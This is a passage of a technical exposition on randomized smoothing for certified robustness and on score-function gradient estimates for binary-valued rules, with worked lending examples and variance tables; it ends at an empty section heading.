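In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) split each image into two smaller ones. One sub-image takes the pixels on one diagonal of every 2 × 2 block, and the other takes the rest. Each sub-image gets its own noise and classifier, and the method adds up the vote shares. The December 2025 method that chooses σ for each image has the same name but is unrelated.

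With two classes, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares for A. To make B win, an attacker has to reduce their sum to 1, and the radius proof shows that this requires

‖δ₁‖₂ + ‖δ₂‖₂ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to the two sub-images. The total length √(‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂²) is smallest when the two changes are equally long, so the certified radius is

R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If both classifiers have the same share p, this is √2·σΦ⁻¹(p), about 41% more than the usual σΦ⁻¹(p). The gain does not depend on d. Xia and colleagues describe the ℓ2 radius of ordinary smoothing as shrinking as 1/√d, citing a 2021 bound that multiplies 5/√d by a typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise that length is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ for any d. Their plot shows a decline because it sets σ = 1/√d.

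For networks trained on noisy images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 42.4% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.4% to 52.0% on ImageNet. At radius 2 on ImageNet, it rose from zero to 21.0%, but ordinary smoothing scored zero only because Xia and colleagues tested it with σ no higher than 0.5. Cohen and colleagues had already reached 19% with σ = 1.

The largest reported gains come from combining the method with diffusion denoising, which raised the CIFAR-10 figure at radius 0.5 from 57.8% to 67.9%, but the theorem does not support these gains. To improve denoising, Xia and colleagues recombine the two noisy sub-images and denoise the whole image, arguing that an adversarial perturbation has little influence on the denoiser. A change to either sub-image can then affect both votes. Each share can therefore fall as far as a perturbation of the full length ‖δ‖₂ allows, and the provable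 radius loses the factor √2.

### Using a limit on the base network

The certificate from Delattre and colleagues, introduced with the radius proof, replaces the worst-case jump with a ramp of width 1/L, where L limits how fast the score for A can change. A ramp is an average of sharp boundaries spread evenly over its width, so the radius R is the solution of

L · ∫ Φ(v/σ) dv = p, with v running from R − 1/(2L) to R + 1/(2L).

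The gain over σΦ⁻¹(p) depends on how wide the ramp is compared with the noise. In the earlier example with L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the ramp is about twice as wide as σ, and the radius grows by 17%. For the noise-trained network with σ = 0.5, the estimate of L was 19, so the ramp is about a tenth as wide as σ. Even if that estimate were a proven upper bound, the radius at p = 0.9 would grow by less than 0.1%.

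A limit on ℓ2 changes doesn't remove the factor √d either. The ramp can run in the direction of increasing brightness, so the new ℓ2 radius still has to be divided by √d. The factor would go away only if L shrank as images got larger.

### Restricting the noise to feasible inputs

Realistic images fill only a tiny part of the space of all pixel values, so we might ignore noisy copies that no real input could resemble. But the usual radius formula can fail if we compute p from only the copies we keep (see the section on the radius proof). *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* proves that the formula remains valid if the set of retained copies is convex. For some other sets, limiting how widely the retained copies spread gives a valid but smaller radius, derived using the Rényi divergence.

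The paper tested a filter of the second kind on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for the same ten classes. The filter keeps a copy only if the copy's position along one learned direction falls in one of two narrow bands. The table shows how many images each method both classified correctly and certified.

| Method | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, Rényi certificate | 892 | 381 |
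| Filter, shares out of all copies | 725 | 0 |
| No filter | 948 | 529 |

Filtering therefore reduced the number of certified images. A second experiment on CIFAR-10 kept only the copies that the network classified with more than 90% confidence. At radius 0.5, the valid certificate covered 32.0% of images, compared with 39.2% without a filter. Applying the usual formula to the retained copies gave 60.1%, but this figure is not a certified accuracy. A search on 128 images found 12 confirmed cases where the label changed inside the radius computed this way.

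The convex case applies to images, because the set of images with all pixel values between 0 and 1 is convex. We can therefore draw Gaussian noise that keeps pixels within this range and still use the formula σΦ⁻¹(p). This might raise p, since f would no longer be given impossible pixel values. But the certified set would still be an ℓ2 ball with ℓ∞ radius r/√d.

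## The gradient of a binary-valued rule

A certificate uses only the value of a smoothed function at one point. To decide how to change an input, we also need the function's gradient. For a binary-valued rule h, which returns only 0 or 1, the smoothed rule is

h_σ(x) = E[h(x + ε)], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The smoothed value h_σ(x) is the probability that h returns 1 under noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that vote shares are a special case. If h returns 1 exactly when a classifier f outputs class A, then h_σ(x) is A's share of the votes.

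### Moving the derivative onto the noise

Let μ be the density of the noise, which is proportional to e^(−‖ε‖²/2σ²). Writing u = x + ε for the noisy copy turns the average into

h_σ(x) = ∫ h(u) μ(u − x) du.

Now x appears only inside μ, so we never have to differentiate h. The gradient of μ(u − x) with respect to x is μ(u − x)·(u − x)/σ², and u − x is the noise, so

∇h_σ(x) = E[h(x + ε) ε] / σ².

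*Certified Defenses III* calls this identity Stein's lemma. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) applies it to general objectives and traces it to likelihood-ratio methods from the 1980s.

The identity holds even if h jumps, because a small step in x changes only the weight that each point u gets in the average, not the value h(u), and the weights change smoothly. So only the noise density has to be well behaved. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is enough for the density to be absolutely continuous, which rules out jumps but allows corners. Laplace noise qualifies, and so does triangular noise, which never exceeds a fixed size. Uniform noise does not, because its density drops abruptly to zero. In one dimension, it turns a step into a straight ramp that has no derivative at the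 corner at each end.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that a Gaussian-smoothed function has derivatives of every order and equals its Taylor series everywhere. Such a function cannot be flat over any region unless it is constant everywhere. The smoothed rule therefore has none of the plateaus that make h useless to an optimiser, although its slope can be extremely small.

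Because h is 0 or 1, only the noisy copies that pass the rule contribute to the average. If m is the mean noise vector among those copies, the identity becomes

∇h_σ(x) = h_σ(x)·m/σ².

The gradient thus points from x towards the centre of the copies that pass.

### A sum over the boundary

Let S be the region where h returns 1. The divergence theorem, which *Notes on unique continuation properties for Partial Differential Equations* (2023) proves for bounded regions whose boundaries may have corners, turns the integral of a gradient over a region into an integral over its boundary. Applied to μ, it gives

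∇h_σ(x) = ∫ μ(u − x) n(u) dA(u), taken over the boundary of S,

where n(u) is the arrow of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, pointing into S. If S is unbounded, we can first cut it off far from x, where the Gaussian weight is negligible.

The smoothed gradient is therefore a weighted sum of arrows along the boundary. Each arrow points towards the inputs that pass, and the nearest parts of the boundary have the largest weights. A corner contributes nothing because it has no length. *Fourier transform of BV functions and applications* (2024) quotes a theorem of De Giorgi that makes this precise for any region with a boundary of finite size. For a square, the theorem leaves out only the four corner points.

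Contributions to the gradient from opposite sides of a thin region nearly cancel. Suppose the only inputs that pass form a strip 0.1σ wide, whose near edge is σ from x. The near edge contributes a slope of 0.242/σ towards the strip and the far edge contributes 0.218/σ away from it, leaving a net slope of only 0.024/σ towards the strip. Smoothing has almost removed the strip, so the gradient gives little indication that it is there.

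### One threshold

Suppose h returns 1 on one side of a flat boundary, and let t be the distance from x to the boundary, positive if x passes and negative if it fails. As with the vote share of a linear classifier,

h_σ = Φ(t/σ), with slope φ(t/σ)/σ.

For the earlier rule that returns 1 when x is at least 2, the slope with σ = 1 is 0.40 at x = 1.9 but about 10⁻⁵⁸⁸ at x = −50, which an ordinary computer rounds to zero. Raising σ to 20 makes the slope at x = −50 0.0007, which is small but usable. At a fixed distance |t| from the boundary, the slope is largest when σ = |t|, where it equals 0.242/|t|. With a smaller σ, noisy samples reach the boundary less often, and a larger σ spreads the rise of h_σ over a longer distance.

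### Income and debt

Consider a lending rule that approves an applicant if income is at least 50 and debt is at most 20, both in thousands. An applicant with income 48 and debt 15 fails, and h is 0 for every nearby applicant too. With σ = 4 for both inputs, the two noise values are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

h_σ = Φ((48 − 50)/4) · Φ((20 − 15)/4) = 0.309 × 0.894 ≈ 0.276.

To get each partial derivative, we differentiate one factor and keep the other:

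- for income, (φ(0.5)/4) × 0.894 ≈ +0.079;
- for debt, −0.309 × (φ(1.25)/4) ≈ −0.014.

At the current point, the pass probability under noise therefore rises at a rate of about 7.9 percentage points per extra thousand of income and falls at about 1.4 points per extra thousand of debt. A full step to an income of 49 raises the probability by 8.3 points because the rate changes along the way.

The noisy copies that pass have an average income of 52.6 and an average debt of 14.2. This average differs from the applicant mainly in having a higher income, and the gradient also points mostly towards higher income. In the boundary picture, the income edge is 2 away from the applicant. The nearest point of the debt edge is the corner at income 50 and debt 20, which is 5.4 away, so the debt edge has much less weight.

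The number 0.276 is the share of hypothetical applicants, scattered around this one, whom the rule would approve. This applicant's own chance of approval is zero. Reducing the debt from 15 to 14 cannot change the rule's decision, because the applicant already meets the debt condition. It changes h_σ only because noise sometimes pushes the debt above 20.

The smoothed rule h_σ also keeps rising after h has switched to 1. At income 50 and debt 15, h returns 1 but h_σ is 0.447. An optimiser that maximises h_σ will therefore keep raising income well past the threshold.

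### Noise level and units

The choice of σ changes both the size and the direction of the gradient. The table gives the results for the same applicant.

| σ | h_σ | Income derivative | Debt derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | +0.054 | −0.00000003 |
| 2 | 0.158 | +0.120 | −0.0014 |
| 4 | 0.276 | +0.079 | −0.014 |
| 8 | 0.295 | +0.035 | −0.016 |
| 16 | 0.280 | +0.015 | −0.011 |

With little noise, the gradient reflects only the condition that the applicant fails, but heavy noise gives the two conditions similar weights because the distances of 48 and 15 from their thresholds are both small compared with σ. As σ grows further, h_σ tends to a quarter for every applicant and the gradient tends to zero.

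The derivatives are probabilities per thousand, so they depend on the units. If we record debt in hundreds and convert its noise level too, the debt derivative becomes −0.0014 per hundred. This means the same thing, but an optimiser that follows the gradient now changes income about 560 times as much as debt, instead of 5.6 times. If we leave σ = 4 for both inputs, we also change the smoothed rule, because the noise on debt is then only 0.4 thousand. The debt derivative is then almost zero.

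A separate noise level σᵢ for each input avoids this. The identity becomes

∂h_σ/∂xᵢ = E[h(x + ε) εᵢ] / σᵢ².

Multiplying each derivative by its σᵢ gives the change per standard deviation of noise, which doesn't depend on the input's units. Here it is +0.31 for income and −0.06 for debt. Petersen and colleagues extend the identity to correlated noise, which would suit incomes and debts that tend to rise together. They also differentiate with respect to the noise level, so an optimiser can adjust σ.

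Noise can produce impossible inputs, such as a negative debt. Discarding them breaks the identity, because the share of copies we keep also changes with x. Setting negative debts to zero before applying h preserves the identity, because a correction made after the Gaussian draw works the same way at every x and can be treated as part of the rule. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* makes the same point about certificates.

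### Averaging the rule's own gradients

Computing the gradient of h at each noisy copy and averaging the results always gives zero for a binary-valued rule, because the gradient is zero away from the boundary and a noisy copy has zero probability of landing exactly on it.

For a smooth function F, the two methods agree, as Yu (2020), in *Randomized smoothing*, sets out:

∇E[F(x + ε)] = E[∇F(x + ε)].

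SmoothGrad, a method for showing which pixels influence a network's answer, relies on the right-hand side. A plain saliency map uses the gradient of the class's score with respect to each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages that gradient over noisy copies of the image. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that this average is exactly the plain saliency map of the smoothed network. They also show that if the scores never exceed M in absolute value, the averaged map cannot change faster than 2M/σ² per unit of distance, which makes it harder for an attacker to alter the explanation with a small change to the image.

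The agreement fails at a jump. If a ramp of small width w replaces the threshold, the gradient on the ramp is 1/w. A noisy copy lands there with probability close to wφ(t/σ)/σ, so the average gradient is close to φ(t/σ)/σ for any small w. As w shrinks, fewer copies land on the ramp, but each has a larger gradient, so the average stays about the same. At w = 0 no copy lands on the ramp, and the average drops to zero.

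The average is hard to measure even before that limit. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a gradient that equals 2N with probability 1/(2N) and is otherwise zero. Its average is 1, but N samples are all zero about 61% of the time.

If a function has both slopes and jumps, averaging its gradients gives a plausible but wrong answer. An example in *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) starts with −θ²/2 and adds 1 whenever s + θ is at least 0, where s is standard Gaussian noise. Its average over s is −θ²/2 + Φ(θ), which has slope −θ + φ(θ) and is largest at θ ≈ 0.37. The averaged gradient is −θ, so an optimiser using it stops at θ = 0, where the true slope is 0.40.

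*Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (2018) gives the general correction, which adds an integral over the boundaries where the function jumps. For a binary-valued rule, that integral is the whole gradient.

### Sigmoids

A common alternative is to replace each threshold in the rule with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−t/s)). This is also a form of smoothing, because the sigmoid is the cumulative distribution function of logistic noise with scale s. For a single threshold, the sigmoid exactly equals the average output under that noise, so no sampling is needed. *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (Petersen, 2022) uses this fact, replaces "and" with a product of probabilities, and extends the method to loops and whole algorithms.

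Logistic noise with a standard deviation of 4 gives the applicant a pass probability of 0.261 and derivatives of +0.084 and −0.011, close to the Gaussian values. The difference is larger far from a threshold. With a standard deviation of 1, the slope ten standard deviations from the threshold is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for logistic noise and 8 × 10⁻²³ for Gaussian noise. Petersen cites the logistic distribution's heavier tails as a reason to prefer it.

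However, multiplying probabilities treats the conditions as independent, which is wrong if they share an input. For example, no income satisfies the rule "income at least 50 and income at most 46", so smoothing the whole rule by adding noise to the input gives zero everywhere. Smoothing each condition separately with Gaussian noise of σ = 4 and multiplying the results instead gives 0.309 × 0.309 ≈ 0.095 at income 48. Petersen's method uses this approximation by design, drawing new noise each time the program reads a variable, because tracking every dependency would quickly require too much computation. It also requires access to the steps inside the rule, whereas the gradient identity needs only the rule's outputs.

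### Straight-through estimators

A straight-through estimator computes the rule's output as usual but uses a slope of 1 for each step when computing the gradient. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons*, Bengio (2013) attributes the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The estimate is biased. Bengio notes that it has the right sign for a single layer of thresholds, but not necessarily for several.

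For the rule with its threshold at 2, the estimator gives a slope of 1 at both x = 1.9 and x = −50. This slope gives an optimiser the direction of the threshold but not its distance. The results for the lending rule depend on how we write it. If we write it as a product of two steps, the estimator gives the applicant an income derivative of 1 and a debt derivative of 0, because the debt derivative is multiplied by the income step, which is 0. An applicant with income 48 and debt 25 fails both conditions, so both derivatives are 0 and an optimiser gets no direction.

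| Method | Income 48, debt 15 | Income 48, debt 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed gradient, σ = 4 | +0.079, −0.014 | +0.009, −0.014 |
| Average of the rule's gradients | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Sigmoids, same standard deviation | +0.084, −0.011 | +0.009, −0.011 |
| Straight-through, product of steps | +1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Straight-through estimators take little compute and are still widely used. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) compared several estimators in programs that learn readable if-then rules from data. One was gradient grafting, which computes the output with the exact rules and sends the gradient back through a continuous copy of them.

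The best estimator varied between rule learners. Replacing DR-Net's straight-through estimator with grafting raised its score by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale. RRL already used grafting, and the best replacement lowered its score by 8.0 points. The estimator was not the main influence on performance. A model with random conditions and learned rule weights did better than every published gradient-trained rule learner in the tests.

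### From the gradient to the certified radius

*Certified Defenses III* uses the gradient identity to give a second proof of the certified radius. The proof bounds how fast h_σ can change at each point between two inputs.

Let p = h_σ(x), choose any direction v of length 1, and write z = v·ε/σ for the noise in that direction, measured in standard deviations. The identity gives the slope of h_σ along v as

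v·∇h_σ(x) = E[h(x + ε) z] / σ.

We want the largest value this can take over all rules with the same p. Such a rule returns 1 on a share p of the noisy copies, and the average is largest if these are the copies with the largest z, which means those with z ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p). Any other choice swaps some of them for copies with a smaller z. For the best choice, the average is the integral of zφ(z) from −Φ⁻¹(p) upwards, which equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). This holds in every direction, including that of the gradient, so

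‖∇h_σ(x)‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ.

A single flat threshold reaches this limit exactly. For the lending rule at σ = 4, the gradient has length 0.0800 and the limit is 0.0836, so near this applicant the rule behaves almost like a single threshold.

The limit is 0.399/σ at p = 0.5, but only 0.176/σ at p = 0.9 and 0.027/σ at p = 0.99. A share close to 1 can therefore fall only slowly at first, so this proof gives larger radii than one that uses the same bound for every x.

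To use the changing limit, we follow Φ⁻¹(h_σ) instead of h_σ. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the chain rule cancels the factor that depends on p:

‖∇Φ⁻¹(h_σ(x))‖ ≤ 1/σ.

Moving x by a distance ‖δ‖ can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(h_σ) by at most ‖δ‖/σ. Φ⁻¹(h_σ) starts at Φ⁻¹(p) and reaches zero when A's share is one half, so A keeps its majority under every perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified radius. With several classes, Φ⁻¹ of a rival's share can rise by at most 1/σ per unit distance, so the gap between it and Φ⁻¹ of A's share closes by at most 2/σ per unit distance, which gives the long formula.

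In the lending example, 72.4% of the noisy copies fail, so the majority verdict is "fail", with a certified radius of 4 × 0.595 ≈ 2.38 thousand. The nearest point where the majority changes is about 2.51 thousand away, so the certificate is close to exact. But it holds only for the smoothed rule's majority verdict, not for the original rule h, which approves the applicant after an income rise of only 2 thousand.

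### Second-order certificates

The certified radius is exact for a single flat threshold, which has the steepest gradient of any rule with the same p. If the gradient measured at x is smaller, we can rule out that worst case and certify a larger radius. Levine et al. and Mohapatra et al. independently derived this second-order certificate, which gives the largest radius that can be certified given p and the length of the gradient.

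The new worst case is a slab. Class A occupies the space between two parallel flat boundaries, with the attack moving straight towards one of them. If the boundaries lie at aσ and bσ from x in the direction of the attack, with a negative and b positive, two equations fix their positions:

Φ(b) − Φ(a) = p and φ(b) − φ(a) = σ‖∇h_σ(x)‖.

The certified radius is rσ, where r solves Φ(b − r) − Φ(a − r) = ½. For the lending rule, with "fail" as class A, this raises the radius from 2.38 to 2.42 thousand.

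The gain is largest when the gradient is zero and x lies in the middle of the slab. The table compares the two radii in that case.

| p | Radius from p alone | Radius if the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 3.29σ |

The gain is small because the gradient can also be zero when the errors lie on only two sides of x, half beyond one boundary and half beyond the other. An attacker can then move towards one half, so the radius is close to the ordinary one for a classifier with half as many errors. Halving the errors adds little to the radius when p is already high. Levine and colleagues describe this as a fundamental negative result, because no better proof can certify a larger radius from the same two measurements.

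Measuring the gradient also takes many noisy copies. The number needed grows in proportion to the input dimension d with the estimator of Levine and colleagues, and in proportion to √d with that of Mohapatra and colleagues. Even for digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, Levine and colleagues saw no significant gain until they used 10 million copies per image.

They therefore propose dipole smoothing, which runs f on pairs of opposite copies, x + ε and x − ε. If f is wrong on both, the two errors lie in opposite directions, so an attacker cannot move towards both at once. The number of copies needed does not depend explicitly on d. If all errors come in such pairs, the radius is the same as for a zero gradient. But if errors on opposite copies are independent and p = 0.9, their formula gives a radius of only 1.31σ, compared with 1.28σ from p alone. The measured gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were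 also modest and came mostly from images with small radii.

The gradient helps more with other kinds of perturbation. The second-order certificate covers a region that extends furthest along the gradient and least in the opposite direction. The ℓ2 radius depends on the shortest direction, so extra room in other directions does not increase it. Mohapatra and colleagues report much larger gains for ℓ1 perturbations and for ℓ2 changes to a single colour channel, which may be unable to point in the shortest direction.

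In principle, using further derivatives could remove the limits that dimension places on certificates based on p alone. The smoothed function equals its Taylor series, so all its derivatives at x together determine its value everywhere, and therefore the exact region where A keeps its majority. But for a CIFAR-10 image, the function already has about 4.7 million distinct second derivatives, and each higher order has far more.

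## Estimating the gradient from zero-one outputs

By the gradient identity, ∇h_σ(x) is the average of h(x + ε)ε/σ² over the noise. We can estimate this average by sampling, much as CERTIFY estimates a vote share:

1. Draw n noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_n from N(0, σ²I).
2. Run h on each noisy copy x + εᵢ.
3. Multiply each noise vector by the output for its copy and divide by σ².
4. Average the n results.

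This is the score-function estimator, which reinforcement-learning researchers call REINFORCE. The score is the gradient of a log-density, here ε/σ². *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* points out that natural evolution strategies, which move a distribution of candidate solutions towards the better ones, use the same estimate if the distribution is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction.

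For the lending applicant with income 48 and debt 15, the estimates from 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 4 are 0.079 for the income derivative (standard error about 0.005) and −0.014 for the debt derivative (standard error about 0.004).

Each weighted noise vector has expected value ∇h_σ(x), so the estimator is unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed rule, even with n = 1, but it does not estimate a gradient of h. *Dimensional Peeking for Low-Variance Gradients in Zeroth-Order Discrete Optimization via Simulation* (2026) makes the same distinction for simulations with branches. *Stochastic Variational Optimization* (Bird, Kunze and Barber, 2018) shows that, for a differentiable function, the difference between the two gradients shrinks in proportion to σ². For a binary-valued rule, reducing σ does not give a useful gradient. The smoothed gradient tends to zero away from the boundary, and on a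 flat boundary its length is 0.40/σ, which grows without limit.

### The cost at a flat boundary

The noise averages to zero, so we can subtract a constant, called a baseline, from every output without changing the expected estimate. With a baseline of ½, every weight is ½ or −½, and its square is always ¼. The expected squared length of one term is therefore

¼ · E‖ε‖²/σ⁴ = d/(4σ²).

If x lies on a flat boundary, the true gradient has squared length φ(0)²/σ² = 1/(2πσ²). This is tiny compared with d/(4σ²) when d is large, so the total variance per sample, added up over all d coordinates, is about d/(4σ²). Averaging n samples divides it by n. The error is then as long as the gradient itself when

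n ≈ πd/2.

That is about 4,800 samples for a CIFAR-10 image and 236,000 for an ImageNet image. These counts don't depend on the noise level. Without the baseline, half the samples contribute ε/σ² and the other half contribute zero, so the variance is d/(2σ²) and we need twice as many samples.

Even with πd/2 samples, the estimate points about 45° away from the true gradient, because the error is nearly perpendicular to it. Reducing the angle to 6° takes about 100 times as many samples. An optimiser can work with less accurate estimates because the errors partly cancel over many small steps, but the total number of evaluations still grows with d.

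### Far from the boundary

At a distance t from a flat boundary, the best constant baseline is close to h_σ(x) itself. The variance per sample is then about h_σ(1 − h_σ)d/σ², and the error matches the gradient at

n ≈ d · h_σ(1 − h_σ)/φ(t/σ)².

| Distance from boundary | Copies that cross it, out of 1,000 | Samples needed, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 4,800 |
| σ | 159 | 7,000 |
| 2σ | 23 | 23,000 |
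| 3σ | 1.3 | 211,000 |
| 4σ | 0.03 | 5.4 million |

If x fails the rule and is 4σ from the boundary, there is a 97% chance that none of 1,000 noisy copies passes, and the estimate without a baseline is then exactly zero. If one copy does pass, the estimate is about 32 times too large in the direction of the gradient and has much larger random components in other directions.

A baseline of ½ makes the estimate worse when every output is 0. Each noise vector then gets the weight −½, so the estimate is a random vector that contains no information about h.

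### Choosing the noise level

The number of samples needed depends on t/σ, so for a single flat boundary more noise always reduces it. Raising σ from t/4 to t reduces the number for CIFAR-10 from 5.4 million to 7,000. Raising σ further brings little improvement and weakens the gradient. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) describes this trade-off for simulated populations.

Heavy noise can also move the optimum. Suppose a rule outputs 1 for inputs between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. With σ = 1, h_σ is highest at 1.5, where it equals 0.48, even though the rule outputs 0 there, because noise often moves the input into one of the two intervals. With σ = 0.25, h_σ is only 0.05 at 1.5 and 0.95 in the middle of each interval.

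A common remedy is to start with a large σ and shrink it during optimisation. Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, halve the smoothing radius at each stage and start each stage from the previous solution. They prove that this finds the global optimum if each halving moves the smoothed function's best point by at most half the current radius and the smoothed function is bowl-shaped around that point. They also assume that the original function has no jumps.

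If the optimiser also adjusts σ, it needs the derivative of h_σ with respect to σ. For a flat boundary, this is −tφ(t/σ)/σ², where t is negative if x fails. Maximising h_σ therefore increases σ while x fails and reduces it once x passes. But far from the boundary, this derivative is as hard to estimate as the gradient.

The smallest usable σ depends on the number of samples. In a task of finding shortest paths on a map, Petersen and colleagues found that the best σ fell as the number of samples grew.

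### Baselines and opposite pairs

We don't know h_σ(x), so we have to estimate the best baseline. The leave-one-out method subtracts from each output the average of the other n − 1 outputs. This keeps the estimator unbiased because the baseline for each sample does not depend on that sample's noise.

Two alternatives are to use h(x) as the baseline, or to draw noise in opposite pairs and average

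(h(x + ε) − h(x − ε)) ε/(2σ²).

Bird and colleagues show that, for a differentiable function F, the variance of the plain estimator contains a term F(x)²/σ², which grows without limit as σ shrinks. Both alternatives remove this term because F(x + ε) and F(x − ε) are close to F(x) when the noise is small. This reasoning fails at the boundary of a binary-valued rule, because half the outputs differ from h(x) by 1 however small the noise is.

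The table gives the total variance per evaluation of h near a flat boundary, in multiples of d/σ², for large d.

| Method | σ inside the passing region | On the boundary | σ outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Baseline h(x) | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Opposite pairs | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Baseline ½ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Pairs do badly on the boundary because the second copy is redundant. If x + ε passes, x − ε fails, and with a baseline of ½ both copies contribute the same vector, ½ε/σ². Petersen and colleagues' experiments on sorting and shortest-path problems are consistent with this. Leave-one-out consistently gave the lowest variance, and pairs helped only with ordinary random sampling without leave-one-out.

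### Spreading the samples evenly

Independent random samples clump and leave gaps. Quasi-random sampling divides the space of possible noise vectors into cells of equal probability and takes one sample from each. Choosing a random point within each cell, instead of its centre, keeps the estimator unbiased.

With one input and 1,000 cells, only the cell that contains the threshold has an uncertain output, so the number of passing copies can vary by at most one. With independent sampling at the boundary, that number has a standard deviation of 16. The advantage shrinks in many dimensions because the boundary crosses a large share of the cells. A full grid also becomes impossible, because even two intervals per input require 2^d cells. Latin hypercube sampling uses only n of the cells, chosen so that each of an input's n intervals receives exactly one sample. Petersen and colleagues found that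 the full grid worked best where it was feasible and that the Latin version was usually next best.

They present quasi-random sampling as new to gradient estimation, but *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (Choromanski, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) had already used it to train robot controllers. Choromanski and colleagues also made the noise vectors exactly perpendicular to one another, so that no two samples explore the same direction, and proved that this reduces the expected squared error. With N opposite pairs, where N is at most d, the reduction is (N − 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. At a flat boundary, the error falls from 0.25/σ² to 0.09/σ² with d pairs, but by only about 6% with d/10 pairs.

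### Other noise distributions

For noise with a different density μ, the weight ε/σ² becomes −∇log μ(ε), and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. Laplace noise of scale b gives each coordinate a weight of 1/b or −1/b, so all samples have weights of equal magnitude, whereas Gaussian noise gives more weight to larger draws.

The best noise distribution depends on the rule. Suppose x lies on the boundary, the baseline is ½, and all noise has the same standard deviation. If the rule is a threshold on a single input, the estimate's error is as large as the gradient at 1.57d samples with Gaussian noise, 1.33d with logistic noise and d with Laplace noise. If the boundary depends equally on many inputs, the sum of their noise is nearly Gaussian, and the figures become 1.57d, 1.72d and 3.14d respectively.

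Petersen and colleagues compared six distributions. In one test, a network learned to sort sets of five images of four-digit numbers, using only the correct order as its training signal. The table gives the share of sets it ordered perfectly, with the sampling method chosen by cross-validation.

| Noise | 256 samples | About 1,000 | About 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 83.1% | 83.9% | 84.4% |
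| Logistic | 82.7% | 84.0% | 84.4% |
| Gumbel | 81.6% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| Laplace | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.4% |
| Triangular | 82.7% | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| Cauchy | 55.6% | 73.0% | 85.1% |

Cauchy noise has infinite variance, which probably explains why it needs so many samples. With it, smoothing a black-box sort reached 85.1%, practically equal to the 85.0% of the best hand-designed differentiable sorting method, but required about 32,000 sorts per training step. This is practical because sorting five numbers is quick.

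On the shortest-path task, smoothing reached 96.6% accuracy with 10,000 samples, compared with 95.8% for the best earlier method. With 100 samples, it still reached at least 90%. Logistic noise worked best on this task and for recovering the camera position from a picture of a teapot. Laplace and triangular noise worked best for tuning a simulated electron microscope. Petersen and colleagues recommend logistic or Laplace noise as a default.

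They also distinguish two ways to apply the smoothing when an algorithm's output feeds into a loss function. We can average the algorithm's outputs and compute the loss of that average, or compute the loss of each output and average the losses. Averaging the outputs requires a loss that accepts fractional outputs, but it worked better whenever they could use many samples.

### Why differentiating through if-statements is biased

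Automatic differentiation, the technique behind backpropagation, applies the chain rule to each arithmetic operation in a program. It follows only the branch that the program takes, so it misses the jumps between branches. Averaging its derivatives over noisy copies of the input fails for the reason given in the previous section. Suppose a courier charges 2 per kilogram, plus 10 for parcels of at least 5 kilograms. Automatic differentiation gives a slope of 2 at every weight, but when noise with σ = 1 is added to the weight, the slope of the average price at 5 kilograms is 2 + 10φ(0) ≈ 5.99.

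*Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger, 2023) expresses the smoothed output as a sum, over all paths through the program, of each path's probability under noise times its average output. Changing the input can change both factors. For a binary-valued rule, the output along each path is constant, so the whole gradient comes from changes in the path probabilities, which automatic differentiation ignores.

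Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, use a test to detect jumps in a simulator and switch to the score-function estimator there. Switching made training more robust in controlled experiments, but they conclude that careful control of the variance often matters more in practical tasks. *Differentiate the Evaluator, Not the Program* (2026) rejects smoothing and keeps every branch exact, so there is no σ to tune, but a parameter that appears only in a branch condition gets no gradient. This may suit programs that are mostly arithmetic, but it leaves a binary-valued rule with no gradient.

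### Smoothing a program without sampling

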